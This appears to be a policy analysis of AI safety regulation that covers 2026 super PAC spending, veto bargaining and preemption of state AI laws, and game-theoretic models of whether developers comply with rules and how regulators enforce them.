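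A rival group that defends legislators weakens the threat. If its spending halves the damage from each attack, six supporters are enough to break even. Higher salience also helps, because legislators then gain more by supporting the duty.

Leading the Future can try to influence elections without persuading voters about AI. Its first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, never mentioned AI directly, Gold reported. The advertisement called him a Trump conservative and referred to American technology investment in the race with China. A super PAC with an unpopular position on AI can similarly attack a candidate over immigration or taxes.

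There is little evidence that the threat has worked, since legislators who drop a bill out of fear have little reason to admit it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of the industry, claimed that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators into leaving AI safety alone. The strategy is plausible, but the claim doesn't identify anyone who gave in. Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida, is a counterexample. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting him, and he later supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

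### Who paid, and where the money went

Leading the Future (2025) said it would support candidates who wanted a "consistent national regulatory framework". In practice, it opposed a patchwork of state laws and favored light federal regulation. Its main rival, Public First, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First.

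| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results in the table come from NDTV Profit. Journalists and the groups compiled these and other published totals before the groups' post-election reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) were due in early December, so the final totals may differ.

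According to HR NEWS, Leading the Future said its network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's FEC filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly. The network also includes a committee for each party and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Scripps News (2026), which reviewed FEC records during the campaign, also put the network's funding at $125 million. It reported that Public First Action, part of the rival group, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

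Both networks concentrated on primaries, on which they had together spent $50.7 million by late October, according to HR NEWS' summary of an analysis of FEC records by The Intercept. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future thought money worked better in primaries because it could make candidates better known and influence their positions on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

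The invented district shows another advantage of primaries. If only 60,000 people vote in the primary and advertising still moves 1,500 votes, the legislator's loss from supporting the duty grows from 600 votes to 1,320, because fewer of the duty's supporters turn out.

The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost in June. Other politicians may have taken his defeat as a warning, but he lost even though Public First outspent Leading the Future, so the race is weak evidence that industry money decides elections.

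Leading the Future also lost some of its own support by attacking Bores. Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees strongly objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again.

In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, though Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. NDTV Profit puts the groups' spending at $4.1 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts it at $4.8 million, including spending by Building the Future, a new super PAC closely tied to the network.

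Two sponsors of state AI laws won seats in the House with help from Public First. The group gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener of California. It also helped Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who made his record on AI laws central to his campaign. Their victories show that a politician well known for regulating AI can still win election, but they don't establish that this record is why either man won.

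### Why the win rates are poor evidence

About 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's. This comparison would be informative only if the two groups had backed candidates with similar chances of winning.

Leading the Future supported many likely winners. In one round of spending it backed Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both Trump-endorsed frontrunners, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported. By the general election, it was mostly supporting candidates in seats observers considered safe, according to Miller and colleagues.

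These results could have occurred even if the money had no effect. If Leading the Future backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance, it should expect 38 of the 40 and about three of the eight to win, or 41 in total. If Public First backed five safe candidates and 12 who each had a 45% chance, it should expect about ten wins. Nobody has published the real chances, but these invented ones match both groups' results.

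The national swing to the Democrats decided many of the other races. President Trump's approval was 38% in early exit polls, and most voters said inflation had caused their families hardship. About seven in ten voters under 30 supported the Democratic candidate for the House, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). In 2024, the youngest voters had split roughly evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris.

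The swing affected both groups' candidates. In Montana, Leading the Future backed the Republican Aaron Flint, who lost to a Democrat in a district that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described as reliably Republican. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, while its Democratic candidates did better. The candidates' party explains these results more simply than their positions on AI do.

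Money is more likely to have mattered in close primaries, because voters can't rely on party labels and few know the candidates well. Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won her North Carolina primary after a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help her, but nobody knows how she would have done without the money.

Spending that helps elect a candidate also doesn't guarantee the candidate's vote in Congress. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the largest beneficiaries of Leading the Future's spending, called for federal AI guardrails after his election.

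### How to isolate the effect of money

The cleanest test would be for a super PAC to list races where it was willing to spend, spend in a randomly chosen half of them, and compare the results. Candidates with and without its support would have the same chances on average before any spending, and a national swing would affect both groups equally.

With 48 races, the experiment would detect only large effects. If results typically differ from forecasts by five percentage points, the margin of error on the difference between two halves of 24 races would be about 2.8 points. An effect of one point could decide a close race, but the experiment would probably miss it. Choosing neighborhoods or television areas at random within each district would give researchers many more comparisons.

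Some congressional districts extend across two television markets, so voters choosing between the same candidates see different amounts of advertising. Researchers could also compare voters on either side of the market boundary, after adjusting for how each area voted in earlier elections.

Neither design would detect a threat that worked. To detect one, researchers would have to study what legislators did in office. Only about a third of US senators face election every two years, so a threat in August 2025 should have affected those running in 2026 more than those running in 2030. A researcher could compare how often senators in the two groups sponsored or publicly supported AI safety bills before and after the threat. The comparison would miss part of the effect if senators with later elections were also afraid, as they might be, since Leading the Future has said it will keep spending in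 2028.

### How the two sides read the result

Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Bores said that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective argued that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. Graham's loss, the victories of Wiener and Rutinel, and the industry's retreat from contested general elections all fit this reading.

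Leading the Future could point to Bores's defeat and to 41 winning candidates who might at least listen to it. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition. On this view, the network needs enough sympathetic members of Congress to block or change a bill, but does not need to make safety rules unpopular.

The two readings can both be right, since one is mainly about public opinion and the other about access to legislators. The first is weakest where it treats opposition to data centers as evidence of support for safety rules. Democrats who campaigned against data centers won in Texas and Ohio, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. In the Pew Research Center poll, 61% of voters said they disliked political leaders who supported building data centers nearby, and 8% said they liked them. But people who oppose a data center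 may be worried about noise, water or electricity bills, and a politician can satisfy them by blocking the building without placing new duties on the company that trains the models.

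## How do vetoes, courts and competing jurisdictions block or reshape safety rules?

An election can change who proposes a safety rule, but the winners usually need other people's consent to enact it. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone who can stop a change in the law a veto player. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argued that laws become harder to change as veto players' preferences move further apart.

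### Bargaining with a veto player

Suppose a legislature wants an audit duty with a strictness of 0.8 and the governor wants 0.2. Each prefers whichever outcome is closer to its own ideal. The legislature makes a proposal, and the governor signs or vetoes it.

With no rule in force, the status quo is 0, and the governor's ideal is 0.2. A rule of 0.4 is equally far from that ideal, so the governor will sign anything up to 0.4, and the legislature proposes 0.4. If a rule of 0.5 already exists, the governor will veto anything stricter and the legislature won't propose anything weaker, so nothing passes.

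| Status quo | Strictest rule the governor would sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Any existing rule between 0.2 and 0.8 stays in place. This prevents a better rule but also protects the existing one, because a governor who wants to weaken a rule of 0.5 needs the legislature's consent.

A token rule can also make the next one weaker. A governor facing no rule (0) will accept a rule as strict as 0.4, but one who already has a rule of 0.1 will accept at most 0.3. Advocates who take a small first step may therefore end up with a weaker rule than if they had waited. But the model assumes that preferences stay fixed, and a first step may change them, for example by showing that audits cost less than the governor feared.

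Adding a veto player matters only if that person's preference is more extreme than those of the existing veto players. A committee chair who wants 0.5 would change nothing in the table, but one who wants 0.1 would reduce the strictest possible new rule from 0.4 to 0.2.

Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to the US Congress in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block a change in either direction. Suppose the 41 most lenient senators want a strictness of 0.3 or less and the 41 strictest want 0.7 or more. Any existing rule between 0.3 and 0.7 survives, even if one party holds a majority. Krehbiel called this range the gridlock interval. A president's veto can widen the interval, because overriding it takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

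After the midterms, Democrats held 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Even if every Democrat supported a safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach a vote. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

### How state laws change the federal bargain

Suppose the lenient side in Congress wants a strictness of 0.2, the strict side wants 0.8, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois already hold developers to 0.5. The simple model predicts deadlock. But suppose complying with several laws bothers the lenient side as much as another 0.2 of strictness would. Its total loss from the status quo is then 0.5, and it would accept a single national rule as strict as 0.7. The strict side would accept anything from 0.5 upwards, so a deal is possible. The side that writes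 the bill will get most of the benefit.

State laws can therefore produce a stricter federal rule than Congress would have passed without them. If no rule had existed, the strict side could have got only 0.4.

Lawsuits against the states have the opposite effect, even before a court rules. Suppose both sides think there is a 40% chance that judges will strike down the state laws and leave no rule. Ignoring the cost of the patchwork, the strict side's expected distance from its ideal is

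0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5

The strict side would now accept a guaranteed rule of 0.3. The lenient side's expected distance from its preferred rule is 0.26, so it would accept up to 0.46. Every rule that both sides prefer to waiting for the court is weaker than the existing 0.5. Colorado's legislature was in a similar position when it rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled.

### California's two bills

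SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has neither requirement. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, makes developers report serious incidents, and protects employees who report dangers.

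The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it had not overridden any governor in more than forty years, so in practice he had the final say. The narrower bill that followed fits the veto model, in which a legislature starting with no existing rule can enact only as much regulation as the governor will sign.

The simple model doesn't explain why legislators passed a bill that the governor would veto. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) suggests one reason, that legislators may not know how strong a bill the governor will accept. Suppose they think the governor is equally likely to accept at most 0.4 or at most 0.6. They could pass 0.4 at once, or try 0.6 and fall back to 0.4 a year later if the governor vetoes it. If W measures the benefit per year, trying 0.6 first gives them a 50% chance of gaining an extra 1 every year and a 50%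 chance of losing 3.2 once. On average, they do better by trying 0.6 if the rule would last more than about three years. A governor who could accept 0.6 may still veto it to get a weaker bill.

Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, objecting that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. But SB 53, which he later signed, also selects models by the computing power used to train them. The bills differ mainly in what they require of developers, which suggests that those requirements mattered to him at least as much as how the models were selected. He may also have learned from the expert group he set up after the veto, since its report recommended an approach based on transparency.

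### The fight over preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which needed only a simple majority because it was part of a budget bill. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

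President Trump then tried to act against state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge the laws in court, though the order itself couldn't repeal them. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion broadband program. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast.

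The White House also put pressure on state legislators. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but if it changed the outcome, the White House acted as an informal veto player in Utah.

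The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026. The department challenged Colorado's law, and in August it backed xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on tools that create fake nude images of real people. The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn* reported that xAI relies on the right to free speech and that the department argued the ban also covered lawful conduct. On August 20, a federal judge was still considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither law concerned catastrophic risk, so these cases are weak evidence of how SB 53 would fare in court.

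An October memorandum merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the administration's term for AI. The new task force took over the old one's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its announced targets are foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, but it also handles civil suits that the Justice Department brings, so it could still sue states.

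The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on a proposed policy statement claiming that federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed the original version of that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC, the privacy group that had criticised Colorado's rewrite, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, but it does not bind a court. In late November the statement was still a proposal, and Broadband Breakfast was asking whether the FTC's theory or the Justice Department's campaign would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

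Congress has clearer authority than either agency, but Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will require support from both parties. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him before persuading Trahan, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Their June 2026 draft combined federal duties with a three-year preemption of state laws on how companies build AI models. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the preemption.

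The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, has a narrower preemption clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

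In some ways the bill is stricter than the laws it would displace. A developer that broke its transparency or audit duties could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, while Illinois can seek at most $1 million for an entire first violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying the order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. California and New York gave their officials no such power. The bargaining model predicts this kind of trade, in which opponents of regulation accept tougher duties in return for a single rule.

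Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote HB 286, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But the preemption clause in the July bill has no expiry date. If the federal duties became outdated, Congress would have to agree on new ones before the states could act again, and the old duties might lie within the gridlock interval. An expiry date would let state laws take effect again automatically and give those who favor lenient rules a reason to negotiate an update.

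The wording could also lead to lawsuits. The bill's duties apply only to companies that train models using more than a certain amount of computing power, but the preemption clause protects companies that build any AI model. If a state tried to regulate a smaller but dangerous model, the developer could argue that the clause forbids this, and the state could reply that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only the largest models.

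On November 19, Trahan proposed replacing the clause with floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only state laws with weaker protections. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that her version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, but that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Floor preemption leaves stricter state laws in place, but it removes much of what the industry hoped to gain from a federal law. In the earlier example, the lenient side would accept 0.7 only to get rid of the patchwork of state laws. If stricter state laws survive, it would again refuse anything above 0.5. Trahan may find it easier to get a floor through a Democratic House than to overcome a filibuster by 41 senators or a presidential veto.

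By November 29 she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. So as of December 2026, no federal statute preempts the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois.

### One national standard or state experiments?

Supporters of a single federal standard argue that state laws can conflict. Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, cited laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it, Keith reported. He added that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too hard. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that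 rests on the association's own assumptions.

The argument about conflicting laws is weaker for frontier safety than for consumer protection. The three states' frontier laws exempt smaller companies from the main duties, and the large developers they cover can afford to file similar reports in each state. If the deadlines differ, a developer can meet them all by following the shortest.

A better argument for national rules is that states don't bear all the costs and benefits of their own laws. The White House made a related point in March 2026 when it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Suppose a state receives a share *b* of the national benefit of an audit duty and bears a share *c* of the cost. It would choose *s* to maximise

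10*bs* − 5*cs*²

which gives *s* = *b*/*c*. A state with 12% of the benefit and 60% of the cost, because most developers are based there, would choose only 0.2. One with 4% of the benefit and 2% of the cost would want a rule twice as strict as the best national one. A national government bears the whole cost and gets the whole benefit within its borders, so it has neither bias.

The shares are invented, but the pattern resembles what happened. California, where most leading developers are based, dropped audit requirements, while Illinois adopted them. But Illinois also acted a year later and had OpenAI's support, which may explain the difference just as well.

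Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can give Congress examples to build on. Those examples won't show within a few years whether a law prevents catastrophes, because catastrophes are so rare. They can show much sooner whether auditors get the access they need or whether a 72-hour deadline produces useful incident reports.

Butler, the head of EPIC, told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general from both parties also called for a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

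The choice depends partly on how well Congress can update its own law. If it could revise the rules every year or two, a single standard would avoid the bias in state lawmaking with few drawbacks. With a 60-vote threshold in the Senate and a divided government, a floor or an expiry date is safer, because either would let some government respond to dangers Congress had not foreseen.

### When companies move and when rules spread

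Countries compete in similar ways, but there is no world legislature to preempt their laws. Governments often fear that a strict rule will drive companies abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the opposite possibility the "Brussels effect". Companies that want to sell in the European Union may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe.

The outcome depends on what each option costs the company. The figures below are invented.

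| Option | Cost if the EU requires safer training methods | Cost if the EU requires a six-month delay before release |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule worldwide | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Follow it only in the EU | $150 million | $300 million |
| Leave the EU market | $800 million | $800 million |

If Europe requires safer training methods, a developer uses them everywhere, because training a separate model for Europe would mean paying many costs twice. A rule that delays release affects only Europe, since the developer can easily release the same model there later. Meta did something similar in 2024 when it withheld new image-processing Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A smaller country has less influence. If its market were worth $50 million to the developer, the developer would leave rather than spend $60 million to comply.

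Relocating helps a company avoid a rule only if the rule depends on where the company operates. The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based, so moving the head office would not avoid it. A limit on training runs inside a country's borders is easier to avoid, but a developer can't quickly move a data center or its staff, and few places have enough electricity for a new site. Companies are therefore more likely to move planned data centers abroad than existing ones.

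Governments can also copy one another's laws, as New York did with much of SB 53. A country with few frontier developers, like a state with a small *c*, has little to lose by adopting strict rules, but those rules affect developers only if they want access to its market. The United States has both a large market and most of the leading developers, so it has the most power to regulate them and the most to lose if they move.

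### When delay improves a rule

Delay can give officials time to find out what a rule will cost. In the earlier example, the social cost of audits is equally likely to be 5*s*² or 10*s*². Officials who don't know which is correct choose a strictness of 0.67 and expect a net benefit of 3.33 a year. If they could find out before choosing, they would choose the best strictness for the actual cost, and the net benefit would average 3.75 a year across the two cases.

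Waiting a year for the answer therefore loses 3.33 once and gains 0.42 in each later year. Waiting is worthwhile only if officials expect to need the rule for more than nine years, counting the year of waiting. Adopting the rule at once and correcting it a year later would be better still, but veto players might block the correction, so officials have more reason to get a rule right before adoption when it would be hard to amend.

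The calculation also assumes that the rule still passes after the delay. If there is a 20% chance that its supporters lose power or interest in the meantime, the expected benefit of the better rule falls from 3.75 to 3 a year. That is less than the 3.33 a year from acting at once, so waiting is worse however long the rule would last.

A delay is more likely to help if someone uses the time to gather missing facts or build missing capacity. Newsom's expert group delivered its report within a year, and SB 53 followed. Trahan and Obernolte published a draft of the FRONTIER Act for comment before introducing it, and Representative Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, credited researchers and advocates with improving it (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

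It also matters whether legislators postpone the vote or only the date on which the duties start. The Illinois audits will begin in 2028 unless opponents pass a new law to stop them, so the veto points that make legislation hard to pass now protect the audits. SB 53's audits never had this protection in California because legislators removed them before the final vote. Even enactment doesn't fully protect a duty, since Colorado and the EU both enacted duties with a later start date, then replaced or postponed them before that date arrived.

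## Do developers obey safety rules once they are adopted?

Once a rule is in force, each developer has to decide whether to follow it. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh the gain from breaking a law against the punishment they expect. By the same reasoning, a developer that cares only about profit complies if

C < pF + L

where C is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance of a penalty and F is the size of the penalty. L is what else the developer expects to lose by breaking the rule, through customers' distrust or exclusion from a market. C includes the cost of any delay to a product as well as the cost of testing it.

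### How large a penalty has to be

If a general-purpose AI model lacks adequate safeguards, the European Union can fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €60 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €1.8 billion. If complying costs €500 million and the fine is all the company would lose by not complying, it will comply only if the chance of a full fine exceeds about 28% (500 ÷ 1,800).

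That figure assumes the maximum fine. If the company expected half the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to exceed 56% for compliance to be cheaper. At a quarter of the maximum, €450 million, breaking the rule would be cheaper even if the fine were certain.

The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the company makes a profit of €3 billion a year in the EU, six months of exclusion would cost it another €1.5 billion. If exclusion accompanied every full fine, the chance of punishment needed to deter the company would fall to 15%. But excluding a widely used model would also disrupt the European businesses that depend on it, so the company may doubt that the Commission would do it. If the company expected exclusion to follow only one fine in five, the chance needed would be 24%.

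The same calculation shows how much penalties differ between laws. The US rows below reuse the invented audit cost of $20 million.

| Rule | Cost of complying | Largest penalty | Chance of penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine alone | €500 million | €1.8 billion | 28% |
| EU fine and six months' exclusion | €500 million | €3.3 billion | 15% |
| Illinois audit law, first violation | $20 million | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
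| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $20 million | $365 million | 5.5% |

Illinois's fines alone would not make a profit-seeking developer pay for an audit. The law may still work, because a developer that openly defied it could lose customers and staff and provoke a harsher law. But compliance would then depend mainly on L.

### When customers reward safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, so they will pay more for a safer model. The developer therefore profits from safety even if the public never blames it for an accident. But it receives only part of the gain, so it may invest too little. A minimum standard increases investment in safety, though a very strict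 one can reduce profits so much that the developer leaves the market.

Tsoy's model covers frequent, minor errors and excludes catastrophes. Businesses can learn which models to avoid from frequent errors, but they can't learn this way about a disaster that has never happened, so L is probably smallest for the risks that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, derive a condition that combines market and legal incentives. In their model, a company produces accurate information if

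(share of users who adopt) × (sales + reputation loss avoided) + (chance of regulation) × (reward + penalty avoided) > cost of accuracy

Suppose sales are worth 4, reputation 2, the reward 3 and the penalty 6, and accuracy costs 10. If all users adopt the product, the chance of regulation must exceed 44% for a company to provide accurate information. If half adopt it, the chance must exceed 78%. If none do, even a 100% chance is not enough. But the model assumes that a company earns nothing from false information, even when users adopt the product. An unsafe AI product can sell well until something goes wrong, so the market may encourage safety less than the model implies.

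### What a regulator can prove

The chance of a penalty also depends on whether the regulator can prove a violation. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can test a model's outputs but can't inspect how the model works. It proves that this regulator can make violations unprofitable without driving out compliant companies only if every random mixture of models that break the rules also breaks the rules.

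Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 75% of dangerous requests about hacking and 75% of those about biology. One model refuses 95% of the hacking requests and 65% of the biology requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 80% in each field and pass without improving either model. If the regulator rejected that result, it would also have to reject a single model with the same scores. Rules that set several separate requirements often have this weakness. The theorem concerns what test results can prove, so a regulator that could inspect the developer's systems would have other ways to detect the trick.

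### When regulators and users respond too

The deterrence condition treats *p* as fixed, but a regulator may stop enforcing a rule if enforcement isn't worth the expense. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to study how users, developers and regulators influence one another. Users choose whether to adopt an AI product, developers choose whether to build a safe or an unsafe one, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules or save the expense.

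Each round of the game has one user, one developer and one regulator. The table shows the payoffs when the user adopts the product and enforcement is cheap.

| Developer | Regulator | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4 | 4 |

The developer earns 4 from a sale, pays 0.5 to make the product safe and loses 1.5 if a regulator punishes it. The regulator receives 4 when the user adopts the product, pays 0.5 to enforce the rules and pays another 0.5 to punish a violation. If the user refuses the product, the developer and regulator receive no income but still pay for any safety work and enforcement. Users gain 4 from a safe product but less from an unsafe one, which may harm them.

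Strategies spread by imitation. Each player compares its payoff with that of a random member of its own group and is more likely to copy that member's strategy if the member earned more. In the simulations, a player copies someone who earned 1 more about 52% of the time, and someone who earned 1 less about 48% of the time, so successful strategies spread slowly and chance affects the outcome. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

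For developers, safety pays if

1.5 × (share of users who adopt) × (share of regulators who enforce) > 0.5

If 60% of users adopt and half of regulators enforce, the left side is 0.45 and unsafe development spreads. With the same enforcement but 70% of users adopting, the left side is 0.525 and safe development spreads.

Regulators in the table always earn more by not enforcing, so enforcement dies out, and a larger fine for developers doesn't change this. Alalawi and colleagues therefore add a reward for catching violations. If the reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of punishment and every user adopts, enforcement is profitable only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once most developers comply, regulators find few violations and stop enforcing, developers start breaking the rules again, and the cycle repeats. A real agency might face a similar cycle if its budget depended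 on the number of cases it brought.

The cycle can end if users refuse products whose regulator has a bad reputation, which Alalawi and colleagues call conditional trust. A lax regulator then loses its income of 4. When all developers comply, a regulator earns more by enforcing the rules than by being lax if at least one user in eight is willing to adopt under a good regulator. In the simulations, conditional trust led to safe products and effective enforcement when enforcement cost little, but not when it cost 5, more than the regulator's whole income.

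Imitation makes sense for private audit firms and US states, which can observe one another's results. It fits the European AI Office less well, since no similar office regulates the same companies under the same law.

### Can users and journalists replace enforcement?

Users also have to keep checking that products are safe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and can pay to monitor it. Suppose a sale is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.3. The developer earns 3.5 a round from a safe product, and 3.7 from selling an unsafe one to a user who never checks. A user who checks stops buying the unsafe product after the first round, which reduces the developer's average over ten rounds to 0.37.

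If enough users check whether products are safe, developers will build safe ones. Checking then seems like a waste of money, so users stop, and unsafe products become profitable again. A penalty above 0.5 would remove developers' incentive to build unsafe products. Bashir and colleagues find that safe, widely used AI arises when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally.

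Most users can't evaluate a frontier model or its regulator, so *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) adds journalists and other commentators as a fourth group. A commentator can pay for an investigation or make an uninformed recommendation. Suppose every user follows the recommendations, an uninformed one is wrong half the time, and the commentator loses 1 in reputation for each error. If an investigation costs 0.5, any positive reward for being right makes it worthwhile. If it costs 5, the reward must exceed 9.

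When commentators investigate developers, an unsafe developer loses the whole sale, worth 4, instead of paying a fine of 1.5. Developers then do better by being safe if more than one user in eight follows the recommendations, even without enforcement. When commentators investigate regulators instead, enforcement is still necessary, but the reporting gives regulators a reason to enforce the rules. For frontier AI, the first result depends on journalists being able to find out how safe a model is, and they usually can't test an unreleased model or read a developer's internal records.

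Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replaced the players in Alalawi and colleagues' game with language models. They told each model its role and the payoffs, then asked it to choose a strategy. In single-round games, conditional trust made agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o more trusting and more compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. Agents based on Mistral Large tended to cooperate when trust was unconditional, but mostly stopped trusting, complying and enforcing when it was conditional.

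The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o began by cooperating but did so less over the ten rounds, while cooperation among Mistral's agents fell at first and later recovered. Because the two language models behaved so differently with the same payoffs, the experiment is better evidence about those models than about real regulators. It is a reason to test conditional trust on people, but it doesn't refute the earlier result.

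In the games that include regulators, regulators earn income from the adoption of AI and from rewards for catching violations. Developers can't pay them to ignore violations, fund a legislator's campaign or lobby for lower penalties. Such spending could change the results considerably. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. A similar cut in Alalawi and colleagues' game would reduce the fine from 1.5 to 0.15. Safety costs 0.5, so violating the rules would be cheaper than complying even if every violation were fined.

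### European enforcement since August 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29.

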